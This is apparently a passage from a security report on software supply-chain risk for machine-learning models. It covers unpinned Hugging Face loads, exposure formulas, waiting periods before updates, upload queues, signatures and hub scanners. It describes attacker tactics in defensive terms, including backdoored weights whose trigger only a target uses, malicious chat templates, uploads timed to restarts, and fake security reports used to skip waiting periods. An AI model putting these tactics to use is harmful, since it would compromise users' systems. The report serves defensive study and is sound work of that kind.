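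Model users, like npm users, can be exposed by version choices that other people make. If an adapter's publisher names a base model without a commit, that reference is unpinned for everyone who uses the adapter, just as an npm maintainer's unpinned dependency can expose everyone downstream. Coordinated pinning might work for models too. If the most popular adapters, serving programs and tutorials included full commit hashes, many people would get fixed versions without having to learn about them. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect would be, and the hashes would need regular updates.

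The npm results are more relevant to the software that loads models. Transformers and vLLM are Python packages with many dependencies, and He and colleagues name PyPI as another registry where most packages accept a range of versions. But only npm installs several versions of one package side by side. A Python environment normally holds only one version of each package, so pinning direct dependencies there should help little but do no harm. Version conflicts take more work to resolve, because the installer has to find a single version that suits every package.

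A team that pins only the model and the Transformers library may still get new versions of dozens of other packages when it sets up its next server. Listing the exact version of every package, as LiteLLM's Docker image does, prevents this.

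## How many users load the newest version, and how often they are exposed

Nearly all public programs that load models from Hugging Face seem to follow a floating channel. In the Silent Injection survey, published by reddotrocket, the security researchers Luke Hinds and Fabian Kammel found 1,668 repositories that used Hugging Face's libraries among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub. Their automated scan rated 1,618 of them (97.0%) unsafe, 48 (2.9%) partly safe and 2 (0.1%) safe. The survey's headline figure of 99% apparently combines the unsafe and partly safe groups.

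The survey is undated but probably comes from mid-2025 or a little later. It recommends a rule for unpinned loads that Hinds wrote for the code checker Bandit, and PyCQA (2025), which maintains Bandit, lists that rule among the changes in the 3 July 2025 release.

Hinds and Kammel treated a load as unpinned if it gave no revision, or gave only a branch name or a tag. They checked tokenizers, datasets and single-file downloads as well as models, so a project that pinned its model could still miss the safe rating because of one dataset in an example script. "Partly safe" presumably means that a project pinned some loads but not others. If so, pinning is rare even for individual loads. The scan flagged 15,320 files, about nine per repository. If developers pinned half of all loads at random, more than 99% of projects with nine loads would be partly safe, but only 3% of the surveyed projects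 were. Projects that pinned everything as a matter of policy would be rated safe, and only two projects were.

The survey covers only public code, which may differ from what runs on real servers. Much public code consists of examples, tests and research projects that nobody deploys. A company can also run an unpinned program safely by copying the model to its own disk or switching the client to offline mode, and neither step has to appear in the source code. The survey counts each repository once, however many people run it, so the 97% is not a share of users or downloads.

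A newer count gives a lower figure. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches for common weaknesses in programs that use language models, and ran it on 692 open-source projects. It found at least one unpinned model call in 381 of them (55.1%), and 15,100 in total. They also tested the tool on files that people had labelled by hand. It flagged 97 unpinned calls and the labellers found 98, with 84 in common, so its 13 false alarms and 14 misses nearly cancelled out in the total.

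The two results differ partly because the surveys sampled different kinds of projects. Every project in the Silent Injection survey used Hugging Face's libraries, while many of the 692 projects call hosted services, where a dated name such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` counts as pinned. Such a name is easier to find and type than a commit hash. The newer tool also reads one file at a time, so it can miss an unpinned name stored in a separate settings file.

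An earlier, smaller study, *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025), found unpinned calls in 72 of 200 projects (36%). For its new GitHub searches, the group required more than 20 stars in that study but accepted projects with as few as three in the later one, so the rise to 55% doesn't show that pinning is becoming rarer.

### How often models change without a new version name

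An unpinned load is risky only because the files behind a name can change, and publishers change them often. Ajibode and colleagues counted 1,282,874 file changes in the 52,227 language-model repositories they examined, using data from March 2024. Of these changes, 524,419 (40.87%) were to weight files.

The paper's abstract describes the 40.87% differently, as the share of weight-file changes that appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. The 41% given earlier for undocumented changes comes from that abstract, and the paper's results show that it is wrong. The true share of weight changes without a new version name is much higher. Only 3,471 of the models had a version number in their name, so even if each number marked one weight change, they would account for 0.66% of the 524,419 changes. This comparison covers names only, and some publishers will have explained a change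 in a commit message or on the model's page.

The study probably overstates how often finished models change. Its averages imply that about 80% of all the models had at least one change to a safetensors file, but only about 86% used that format, so the count almost certainly includes first uploads. Publishers also split large models across many files, so one new version may count as several changes. A firmer conclusion is that users can tell almost nothing from a model's name about whether its weights have changed.

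Customers of hosted services have a similar problem. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of which dated version each floating name pointed to. DeepSeek has used the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times.

Developers do not often revisit their choice of model. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects. Developers had added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 comparisons (14.4%), about a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries. They mostly added models and kept the old ones. A model name without a pinned version can therefore stay in a program through many releases, while the program picks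 up each new upload.

### The chance of fetching a malicious version

Suppose that a malicious version is live for *D* days and that a user's program reloads the model every *U* days. The attacker uploads the version at a random point in the user's cycle. If *D* is shorter than *U*, the program fetches the malicious version only if the upload falls within the last *D* days before a reload, which has a chance of *D*/*U*. If *D* is at least as long as *U*, the program always reloads before the version disappears. The chance of fetching it is therefore

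*P* = min(1, *D*/*U*)

For a version live for one day, this gives 100% with daily reloads, 14% with weekly reloads and 3% with monthly reloads. The other rows below use live times from the recorded cases.

| Live time | Daily reload | Weekly reload | Monthly reload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes (LiteLLM) | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 3.5 hours (axios) | 15% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 day | 100% | 14% | 3% |
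| 3 days (Mir2k, at most) | 100% | 43% | 10% |
| 10 days (postmark-mcp, at most) | 100% | 100% | 33% |

The two shortest live times come from npm and PyPI, and a malicious model update could well last longer.

*P* is also the expected share of users who fetch the version. If 10,000 programs reload a model weekly at scattered times, a version live for one day reaches about 1,400 of them.

If users reload at different intervals, the calculation has to treat each group separately. Suppose half of a model's users reload daily and half monthly. A version that is live for one day reaches 100% of the first group and 3% of the second, or about 52% overall. Using the average interval of 15.5 days would give only 6%. Averaging live times can instead overestimate exposure. If half of all malicious versions last an hour and half last 30 days, a user who reloads weekly fetches about 50% of them, but using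 the average live time of 15 days would give 100%.

Many programs have no regular schedule and reload after a crash or a new release. If reloads happen at random times, on average every *U* days, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 − e^(−*D*/*U*)

For a version that is live for one day, this gives a 63% chance of loading it for users who reload daily on average, 13% for those who reload weekly and 3% for those who reload monthly. Irregular reloading reduces exposure mainly when the version is live for about as long as the usual interval between reloads.

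### Services with many machines or models

A large online service may start new machines whenever traffic rises. Each new machine downloads the newest version, so the service as a whole downloads it far more often than any single machine does. If the service starts 50 machines a day at even intervals, one downloads the newest version about every 29 minutes. At least one machine would be certain to download a malicious version that was live for 40 minutes. If the machines started at random times, the chance would be about 75%.

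Machines already running would keep the old files, so the company could have clean and malicious copies serving customers at the same time. It can avoid this by having all its machines download from one internal copy. How often it is exposed then depends on how often it updates that copy.

Even a single start can mix files from two commits if the publisher uploads a new version partway through. Checkmarx's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* describes loading code that could check the files from one commit and then load those from another. Checkmarx rates the flaw as low severity.

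A program that uses several models gives attackers more opportunities. Suppose that each model has a chance *q* of a malicious update in a given year, independently of the others. For a program with *n* unpinned models, the chance of fetching at least one malicious version that year is

1 − (1 − *qP*)^*n*

With 20 models, a *q* of one in a thousand and a live time of one day, this is about 2% for a program that reloads daily, 0.3% for one that reloads weekly and 0.07% for one that reloads monthly. Nobody has measured *q*, so one in a thousand is only an illustration. But whenever the risk per model is small, 20 models carry nearly 20 times the risk of one.

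The models may not be independent. If all 20 come from the same publisher, the chance of an attack is closer to that for a single model, but someone who steals the publisher's account can replace all of them at once. The Python packages that load the models add more floating references, and the npm simulation by He and colleagues found that software projects can have hundreds of these.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

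The formula treats the upload time as random, but an attacker can choose it. Many companies restart servers or rebuild their software at predictable times, such as overnight or early on Monday. If an attacker knows when a weekly restart happens, a version that is live for only 20 minutes around that time is certain to reach the company, although the formula would give a chance of 0.2%. Restarting at an unpredictable time each week would lower the actual chance to about 0.2%. An attacker can also persuade people to reload sooner by announcing an urgent fix.

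The formula can also mislead when an attack targets one user. A public hub normally gives everyone the same files, but an attacker can write code that does harm only on the target's machines, or plant a backdoor whose trigger only the target is likely to use. Other users then fetch the malicious version without seeing anything wrong, so it may stay live for months. *P* reaches 100% for nearly everyone who follows the main branch, including the target, but most of them are not harmed.

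How long a malicious version stays live also depends on how quickly people load new versions, because somebody usually has to run or inspect the files before anyone can report them. If all of a model's users switched from reloading it daily to reloading it monthly, attacks would probably last longer, and the 3% in the table would be too low.

The formula overstates the risk for programs in offline mode and for machines that use stored files because the hub does not respond in time. For users who pin their models, *U* is the time between pin updates, if they take the newest version each time without checking it.

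### Automated warnings about unpinned loads

Bandit's rule B615 can find many unpinned loads before a program goes into use. It covers the usual functions for loading models, tokenizers, datasets, single files and whole repositories. According to Bandit's documentation, the rule reports each unpinned load it finds as a medium-severity problem with high confidence. A team can run Bandit on every proposed code change and reject any that adds an unpinned load.

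The rule used to give false alarms when a developer stored the revision in a variable, a sensible way to keep all the hashes in one place. PyCQA (2026) lists a fix in a February release. If the scanner behind the Silent Injection survey had the same fault, it would have rated some careful projects as unsafe. Accepting variables also has a drawback: if a checker cannot determine a variable's value, it cannot distinguish a commit hash from the word "main".

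Such checks take little computing time. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues ran their tool on 171,194 files in just over ten hours on a laptop, and half the files took less than about 0.02 seconds each. They suggest routing all of a project's model calls through one function that accepts only pinned names. This gives developers a single place to check and makes a tool that reads one file at a time less likely to miss something.

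A model's custom code needs the same check for any downloads it makes. When Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit on such code, B615 was the most common medium-severity warning on each of Hugging Face, OpenCSG (983 warnings) and ModelScope (466). To pin these downloads, a user has to edit the code or ask the publisher to do so.

Bandit reads only Python code, so it cannot check model names in Ollama commands or cloud service settings. A checker also cannot tell whether the software uses the specified revision. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) describes a fault in vLLM that could make it load custom code, GGUF files or image-processing files from an unpinned version even when the operator had set a revision. The operator's settings would have passed any check for a missing pin, and only a record of what the program downloaded would have exposed the problem.

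## Waiting before installing a new version

A waiting period, or cooldown, is a rule that a program installs a new version only after it has been public for a set time, such as three days. The delay is meant to give people time to find a malicious version, and the hub time to remove it, before the program installs it.

If a malicious version is live for *D* days, a program with a wait of *c* days ignores it for the first *c* of them, so only *D* − *c* days remain. If the program looks for new versions every *U* days, its chance of installing the malicious one becomes

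*P* = min(1, max(0, *D* − *c*)/*U*)

The max keeps the result from falling below zero when the version disappears before the wait ends. If a version is live for two days and the wait is three, *D* − *c* is negative and the chance of installing it is zero, however often the program updates. If the version is live for 180 days and the wait is seven, 173 days remain. A program that updates monthly is still certain to install it, and one that updates once a year has a 47% chance, instead of 49% without the wait.

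The table gives the chance for a program that updates every 30 days. The figure of about five weeks for how long the xz backdoor was live comes from *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), an essay critical of waiting periods.

| Live time | No wait | 3-day wait | 7-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 hours (axios) | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 days (Mir2k, at most) | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 days (postmark-mcp, at most) | 33% | 23% | 10% |
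| 35 days (xz) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 180 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some malicious packages stay available far longer than any practical waiting period. According to *CHASE* (2026), a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads.

### Which clock to use

A waiting period doesn't protect users if an attacker can fake the date it starts from. The date on a Git commit comes from the computer that made the commit, so an attacker can backdate a new one by months. The wait has to be counted from the hub's own record of when the files became available, or from the user's record of when they first appeared.

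Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies, normally counts the waiting period from the moment a release appears on its registry. But Andrew Nesbitt, who surveyed waiting periods across programming tools, found that for GitHub Actions (ready-made steps for automated jobs, such as the Trivy scan) it counts from the date of the commit behind the tag. A release published yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait if its commit is 100 days old.

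The waiting period also has to restart with each version. If it ran from the day a tag first appeared, an attacker could move an old tag to malicious files and the wait would already be over. In *Dependency cooldowns*, Schneider points out that a hijacked tag needs no new version number, so a wait alone cannot help, and recommends combining it with full commit hashes. The user then waits before accepting each new hash.

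Models on Hugging Face need one more precaution, because a bad commit can stay in the history after the publisher repairs the model. Suppose an attacker uploads a malicious version on Monday and the publisher restores the clean files on Wednesday. On Thursday, a program looks for the newest commit that is at least three days old. Wednesday's repair is too recent, so the program installs Monday's malicious version.

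A safer rule is to accept a commit only if it is the newest on main and has been for *c* days. Monday's commit then never qualifies. But a repository that changes every two days never satisfies a three-day wait, so someone has to choose a commit by hand. According to Nesbitt, developers of the Dart language's package manager are discussing a related rule that would skip any version that a newer one soon replaced, because the quick replacement probably fixed a fault.

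### A waiting period in the Mir2k case

Mir2k's harmful chat templates were live for three days at most, so a three-day wait would have kept a program from installing them, however often it updated. A two-day wait would have left up to one day of exposure, giving a program that updates weekly up to a 14% chance of installing them.

But the owner had uploaded the first model on 22 November. A user who waited three days could have installed it on 25 November, the day before its template changed, and would have had the hidden program on disk. A seven-day wait would have lasted until 29 November, and Hugging Face had disabled both models by then.

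The case also shows why a waiting period should not be based on the age of the repository. On 26 November the first model was four days old, so a three-day wait counted from its first upload would have allowed the new template immediately.

The altered templates were online only briefly because Düzgün happened to scan the whole hub on the day they changed. If nobody had noticed them for a month, waiting three days before installing a new version would have lowered the chance of installing one only from 100% to 90% for someone who updates monthly.

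### How quickly people find malicious packages

The best-known evidence for waiting comes from William Woodruff, who examined ten prominent attacks on open-source software from 2024 and 2025, including the one on xz. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts his argument that attackers may prepare for weeks or months, but somebody usually finds the malicious version within days of its release. Eight of the ten attacks could reach users for less than a week. Woodruff calculated that a seven-day wait would have protected users from most of the attacks, and a 14-day wait from all but one.

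With only ten cases, the true share of attacks that last less than a week could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, even if the cases were a random selection. All ten also became famous, so the sample favors attacks that somebody noticed.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a larger review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and likewise concludes that waiting could have filtered out most of them. In September 2025, for instance, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen password to publish malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together had over 2 billion weekly downloads. The malicious versions were live for roughly two hours. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) adds that the malicious packages in s1ngularity, another npm attack, were live for about four hours. A 12-hour wait would have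 been enough to avoid both that attack and the axios one.

Woodruff describes the benefit as an 80–90% reduction in exposure, but how much a user gains depends on how often they update. Suppose that 80% of malicious versions are live for one day and 20% for 180 days. A three-day wait then has these effects:

| Updates | Chance without a wait | Chance with a 3-day wait | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
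| Daily | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Weekly | 31% | 20% | 36% |
| Monthly | 23% | 20% | 12% |

Someone who updates monthly would have avoided nearly all the short attacks even without a waiting period. But many users update more often. Datadog found that half the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

insanitybit objects that all this evidence comes from a time when attackers could expect their targets to update quickly. If waiting became normal, attackers might write malware that stays quiet for the first week or two. Datadog, which recommends waiting, expects the same from patient attackers and notes that code takes longer to find if it does not run on installation. The past live times therefore show what a wait would have done against those attacks, and probably overstate what it will do once most users wait.

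### Dependabot and the choice of three or seven days

Dependabot has offered a waiting period since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,462 of the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories were active and used Dependabot with a working configuration. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) had adopted the waiting period. None had abandoned it altogether, and the few that removed it from some packages did so because of technical problems.

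The researchers counted settings separately for each kind of package a repository used, such as npm or Python packages. Of the 244 settings with a general delay, 157 (64.3%) used seven days, and the rest ranged from two to 42 days. Six settings later went up from three or four days to seven, and none went down.

Many projects probably chose seven days to satisfy an automated checker, which makes this preference less informative. Tanaka and colleagues identified a reason for 92 of the 135 adoptions, and a checker's warning had prompted 43 of those. Their example of such a checker is zizmor, which by default flags any wait shorter than seven days, according to Nesbitt.

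In July 2026, after the study's data ended, GitHub made a three-day wait the default, though projects can choose another period or opt out (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). GitHub argues that three days outlasts most of these attacks without holding back updates longer than necessary. Tanaka and colleagues say their study does not establish that either three or seven days is best. The code editor VS Code waits two hours before it updates an extension automatically, while the security company Snyk holds back its automatic upgrade proposals for 21 days.

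### Late security fixes and exemptions

A user who waits a week before installing every update also waits a week for security fixes. Willison (2025) gives this as the main argument against waiting, since attackers can exploit a known security hole until the user installs the fix. Willison suggests following security advisories and installing those fixes sooner.

The risk of installing a fix late depends on how quickly attackers exploit the hole. In the comments under Brockmeier's article, one reader argued that language models can now work out what a fix repairs and turn it into an attack very quickly. Another replied that attackers cannot try every hole on every site at once. If they reach 1% of sites a day, a site that waits a week has about a 7% chance of being attacked before it installs the fix. An attack that spreads by itself from machine to machine would leave much less time.

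*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a tool that does the opposite of waiting. It stops AI coding agents from adding a package with a version range that excludes the latest release. Without the tool, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of test runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Requiring the latest release helps against known vulnerabilities, but a coding agent that needed axios during the three and a half hours of the attack would probably have installed the malicious release. Neither approach is safe on its own, because the newest version may not be the safest and the registry cannot identify which version is.

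Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait, which attackers could exploit. insanitybit describes a possible attack in which someone puts malicious code into a new version of a package, then reports a flaw in the previous version to the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws. Tools that rely on the report would install the malicious version early as an urgent fix. A commenter under Brockmeier's article doubted that many attackers would try this, because a security report draws attention to the release they want to hide. That is a fair point about a crude attack, but an attacker who needs only a few hours may not mind the attention.

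Exempting trusted publishers is even riskier. VS Code skips its delay for extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, among others. These companies are unlikely to turn malicious, but the exemption would also apply to updates from an attacker who had taken over one of their accounts, when the delay would be most useful.

Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, is testing a narrower exemption from the waiting period. A developer who needs a new release early requests that exact version, and Cargo records the choice in the project's lockfile, so the exemption does not extend to later releases. A team could do the same for models by exempting a single commit hash after someone has read the changes.

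Model weights seldom need urgent fixes, so waiting to install a new version does little harm. A team might reasonably wait seven days or more for weights, and only two or three for the Transformers library.

### Does waiting depend on other people's losses?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects to waiting on both moral and practical grounds. Paterson argues that people who wait use others as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers", relying on them to install the new version first and suffer the attack. One person can benefit from waiting, but if everybody waited, nobody would be left to discover the problem.

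Woodruff replies that security companies do most of the detecting, and that they scan new releases as soon as they appear because finding malware is good publicity. In the Lobsters discussion thread *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Woodruff says that these companies, not victims, detected the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. A participant in another thread, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, points out that a package's owner can also notice a release that nobody on the team made. Neither kind of discovery requires anyone to run the malicious version.

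The disagreement comes down to who would find a given attack. Suppose that scanners or the real owner would find a malicious version *s* days after its publication, and that ordinary users would notice it *u* days after they start installing it. If everyone waits *c* days, users cannot start before day *c*, so discovery comes on day *s* or day *c* + *u*, whichever is earlier. Users are then exposed for

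max(0, min(*s* − *c*, *u*)) days

If users would notice an attack two days after installing it, the protection from a three-day wait depends on how fast scanners find the attack and, if they are slow, on how many people wait. If scanners need one day, nobody who waits is exposed. If scanners need 200 days and only a few people wait, everyone else discovers the attack on day two and those few are safe. But if everyone waits, they all install the version on day three and discover the attack on day five, so they are exposed for two days, just as they would have been without a wait. Woodruff is right about attacks that scanners find during the wait, and Paterson is right about attacks that scanners find much later.

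The engineer who found the xz backdoor was running a test version of the operating system Debian, and no scanner had reported the problem. Woodruff thinks it is unrealistic to expect everyone to wait, since some people always want the newest version and accept the risk. Debian's test versions rely on such people. But many people whose programs load a model from the main branch never chose to accept that risk.

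Scanners also miss many malicious packages on package registries, where they have been in use for years. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a three-month scan of PyPI that found 219 malicious packages absent from two leading databases of such packages. PyPI confirmed and removed all 219 after the researchers reported them, but people or automated systems had already downloaded them 39,420 times.

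### Upload queues

Paterson proposes an upload queue at the registry. Publishers would submit new versions as usual, but the registry would hold each one for a few days before serving it to the public. During that time, scanners could examine it, anyone could see what had changed, and volunteers could try it. The registry would also notify every maintainer that the version is in the queue.

Unlike individual waits, a queue protects people who have never heard of waiting periods, and it covers packages that a developer installs by hand, outside the project that has the wait in its settings. It also makes a stolen account less useful to a thief, because the real owner gets a notification about the thief's release while it is still in the queue.

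Debian already has a similar delay. New packages first enter its "unstable" version and move to "testing" after two to ten days. gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, offers an optional address where new releases appear only after 48 hours.

Critics commenting on Brockmeier's article noted that a queue needs a way to let urgent fixes through, which brings back the problem of false emergencies. A queue would also slow down developers who publish a small library and want to use it in their own project the same afternoon. Woodruff agrees that queues would be better than individual waits but thinks instant publication will be hard to take away now that developers are used to it.

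Another option is a phased rollout, in which the registry gives a new version to a small share of users first and to the rest later. In *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, quad favors this because waiting relies on someone else to install first. A phased rollout still exposes some users, but it limits how many, and those users can notice a problem.

The case for a queue is stronger on model hubs than on package registries, because nearly all public programs that load models follow the main branch. If a hub served the main branch as it stood three days earlier, and gave the newest commit only to those who asked for it, even programs that specify no revision would have a waiting period. Publishers could still release new models at once if the queue applied only to changes in existing repositories. That exception would let through models that are malicious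 from the first upload, but the queue would still stop malicious updates from reaching existing users immediately. However, popular models often need corrections in their first days, and many publishers would dislike the delay.

### Building a waiting period for models

No model hub or model client appears to offer a waiting period. Nesbitt's survey covers about twenty tools that offer one, including all the main installers for JavaScript and Python packages, but none downloads models. A team can therefore use a standard setting to delay installing new versions of PyTorch and Transformers, but new versions of the model still become available to it as soon as the publisher uploads them.

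Nesbitt observes that waiting periods spread fastest where registries already published upload times, because the installer then only had to ignore recent versions. Hugging Face shows dated commit histories, so much of the information is there. But if a publisher uploads through Git, the commit's date may come from the publisher's own machine. It is safer for a team to keep its own record:

1. Once a day, a small program asks the hub for the hash of the newest commit on main, for every repository the team depends on. This includes separate repositories for tokenizers, base models and custom code.
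2. It stores each hash with the time at which it first saw it, by its own clock.
3. If the hash has changed since the last check, the count for that repository starts again from zero.
4. When the same hash has been newest for the full waiting period, the program proposes it as the new pin, and someone checks the changes.
5. Production machines load only the pinned hash.

With one check a day, a commit may be up to a day older than its recorded date, so the team waits slightly longer than planned. The daily check can also miss a commit that is added and removed between two checks, but the team would never install that commit. A team that wants to know about suspicious changes as well as avoid them can use Hugging Face's webhooks, which would catch such a commit and give a more exact time.

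Ollama users cannot request an old version by its digest. They can instead download a model to a separate machine, leave it unused for a week and then check whether the library still lists the same digest. If the digest has changed or the model has disappeared, they should find out why before using their copy.

Users also have to search for warnings at the end of the wait, since a hub may remove a model while copies stay available elsewhere, like the one Cornelißen found in Ollama's library. Package registries have the same problem on a larger scale. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* counted over 4,500 malicious packages on sites that keep copies of PyPI, and the copy at Tsinghua University alone had more than 2,010 affected versions. For someone who downloads from such a copy, *D* does not end when the original is removed.

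### Detection on model hubs

It is known for only a few malicious models how long they stayed live on Hugging Face, and most of those times are short. All except Mir2k's involve models that were harmful from their first upload, so they show how quickly people find malicious files on the hub rather than how quickly they notice a change to a trusted model.

| Case | Live time | Would a 3-day wait have been enough? | Would a 7-day wait? |
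|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Llama model and related repositories, November 2026 | Less than a day | Yes | Yes |
| Mir2k's altered templates, November 2026 | Three days at most | Yes | Yes |
| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | Three to five days | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency mining campaign, autumn 2026 | Unknown for most repositories, weeks for the whole campaign | Unknown | Unknown |

Researchers found the fake Qwen2 model after three days, and Hugging Face removed it within two days of their report, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026). The mining campaign began in September, and one copy of its main repository was still available on 31 October, when Antipov wrote about it.

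Other malicious files went unnoticed until someone looked for them. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested 77,974 model files from Hugging Face repositories last changed in 2025 and found 23 that ran system commands or opened a connection for an attacker. That is about 3 in 10,000, and some may have been other researchers' experiments. But all 23 were still available to download, so no earlier check had led to their removal.

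Woodruff's reply to the free-rider objection assumes that many companies scan every new release, which is less true of models. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Hugging Face was the only major model hub with built-in scanners. Its scanners missed the mining campaign, and they had either cleared the fake Qwen2 model or not yet examined it when researchers found it. The evidence from npm and PyPI applies best to custom code, where an attack looks much like one in an ordinary package. It applies less well to chat templates and hardly at all to weights.

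For a backdoor in a model's weights, both *s* and *u* could be months or years. A seven-day wait would then do little more than delay the attack by a week, and a wait long enough to help would use up most of a new model's useful life.

Waiting can still help against altered weights if the attacker has stolen the publisher's account, because the real owner may notice the upload and warn users within a day or two. If the publisher is the attacker, no such warning will come, and waiting helps only if the team uses the time to test the new version.

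## Checking an update before accepting it

A team that waits a week before installing a new version can use that time to examine it. No single check covers a whole repository. A signature identifies who released the files, a comparison with the old version shows changes in code and templates, and tests can reveal some changes in the weights. All three checks may miss a backdoor with a secret trigger, so the team also has to limit what the model can do when it runs.

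### Signatures

A digital signature lets a user confirm that a particular publisher released a set of files and that nobody has changed them since. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard for signing models. The signer lists every file with its hash and then signs the list, so one signature can cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and code. The check fails if even one byte of a listed file has changed.

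Publishers often find private keys hard to keep safe. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a proof of identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the steps:

1. The publisher's training program proves to Sigstore which person or automated job it belongs to.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the model, and the signature and certificate go into a public log.
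4. The user checks the signature against the identity they expect.

The last step matters because strangers can also get valid signatures in their own names. A company can search the public log for signatures made in its name that it did not authorise.

A signature check stops an attacker who has stolen a publisher's hub password but cannot sign as the publisher. Axios users who required a signature from the project's automated release system would have rejected the malicious version. The same check might not have helped LiteLLM's users, since the attackers probably got in through the release process and may have been able to sign there too. A stranger who registers a deleted account's name would normally fail the check, because the name doesn't come with the old owner's signing identity.

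A publisher who turns malicious can sign a harmful version like any other, and an honest publisher who has accepted a harmful contribution will sign it too.

Signatures also help if an attacker breaks into the hub. The attacker could supply a harmful file with a matching hash, but could not produce the publisher's signature for it. This protection works only if the publisher signs the model before uploading it. Sigstore suggests that hubs could sign unsigned models when they arrive, but an attacker who controlled the hub might then sign models too.

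HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, says NVIDIA's NGC catalogue has adopted it. Most models on Hugging Face probably aren't signed, so most teams can't require a signature. But if a publisher signed its earlier versions, an unsigned update is a good reason to hold off and ask the publisher why the signature is missing.

### Stolen keys and replayed versions

A signature does not show that a version is current. Suppose a publisher fixes a security hole in a model's custom code. An attacker who controls the connection to the hub could keep serving the vulnerable version, and its signature would still be valid.

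The Update Framework, a design for software update systems, protects against such replays and limits the damage from a stolen key. It divides the signed information into four parts:

- The root file names the keys that may sign the other parts, and how many of them must sign.
- The targets file lists the downloadable files and their hashes.
- The snapshot file records which versions of the lists belong together.
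- The timestamp file names the newest snapshot and expires quickly, for example after a day.

The user's software stores the highest version number it has seen and rejects anything lower. It also rejects an expired timestamp, so an attacker who blocks new information can hide an update only for a short time.

Requiring several signatures makes a stolen key less useful. Suppose that each of five keys has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, and that a release needs three signatures. The chance that a thief gets at least three keys is

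10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

With a single key, it would be 5%. The benefit is smaller if the same person keeps all five keys on one laptop.

No major model hub appears to use The Update Framework for its models. Users who request a full commit hash are safe from replays, because an older version has a different hash. They are still exposed when they look for a new version. A team that records the newest commit every day can notice if the main branch returns to a commit from last month. The publisher may have undone a change, but the team should find out why before updating.

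### Comparing the files

Comparing the old and new versions is probably the most useful check for the effort it takes. A reviewer starts with the list of files and looks for new Python files, a new Pickle file or a missing safetensors file. The reviewer then reads the changed lines in the code, configuration, tokenizer files and chat template. If the configuration now selects code from another repository, the reviewer has to read that code too.

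A file's size can also show that a model is incomplete. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs about 16 GB, so a much smaller file can't contain the whole model. The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 had a configuration for a 24-layer network, which would need hundreds of megabytes. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, its weight file was 10.2 kilobytes.

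The program in the Mir2k models added about 11 megabytes to files of several gigabytes, so a rough size check would have missed it. Only an exact check against the length in the header would have exposed it. Düzgün notes that the safetensors loader does this check itself and rejects a file with extra data at the end. For GGUF files, Düzgün published gguf-radar, a tool that inspects the template and any hidden data without running the model and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Cornelißen had not tested the tool, which was two days old at the time, and advised people to read its code and run it in isolation.

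Comparing versions would not have revealed that program either, because it was there from the first upload. A team therefore has to fully inspect the first version it adopts.

Users of llama.cpp can avoid some of the checking by loading a chat template from a separate file that they have reviewed, as ThreatRoundup recommends. A new template inside the model file then has no effect until someone copies it into the separate file.

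### What hub scanners find and miss

Hugging Face runs several automated scanners. One is ClamAV, an antivirus program that Cisco has adapted for the hub, and another lists the functions that a Pickle file calls. The hub also shows results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. These scanners are good at recognising known malware and obvious calls to dangerous functions, but they missed several attacks in 2026:

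| Case | Scanner results | What a person could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model, March | "No issue", or still waiting | A weight file of 10 kilobytes |
| Cryptocurrency mining campaign, autumn | No detection | No model in the most popular repository |
| Mir2k, November | No alert from antivirus or Pickle scanners | Data after the end of the weights, and later a strange template |
| Second model from the fake Llama account, November | No warning | Custom code but no weights |

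Three of the four contained no real model, so checking for weights of a plausible size would have exposed them. That check wouldn't work against a malicious update to a genuine model, because the update would normally still include the model's weights.

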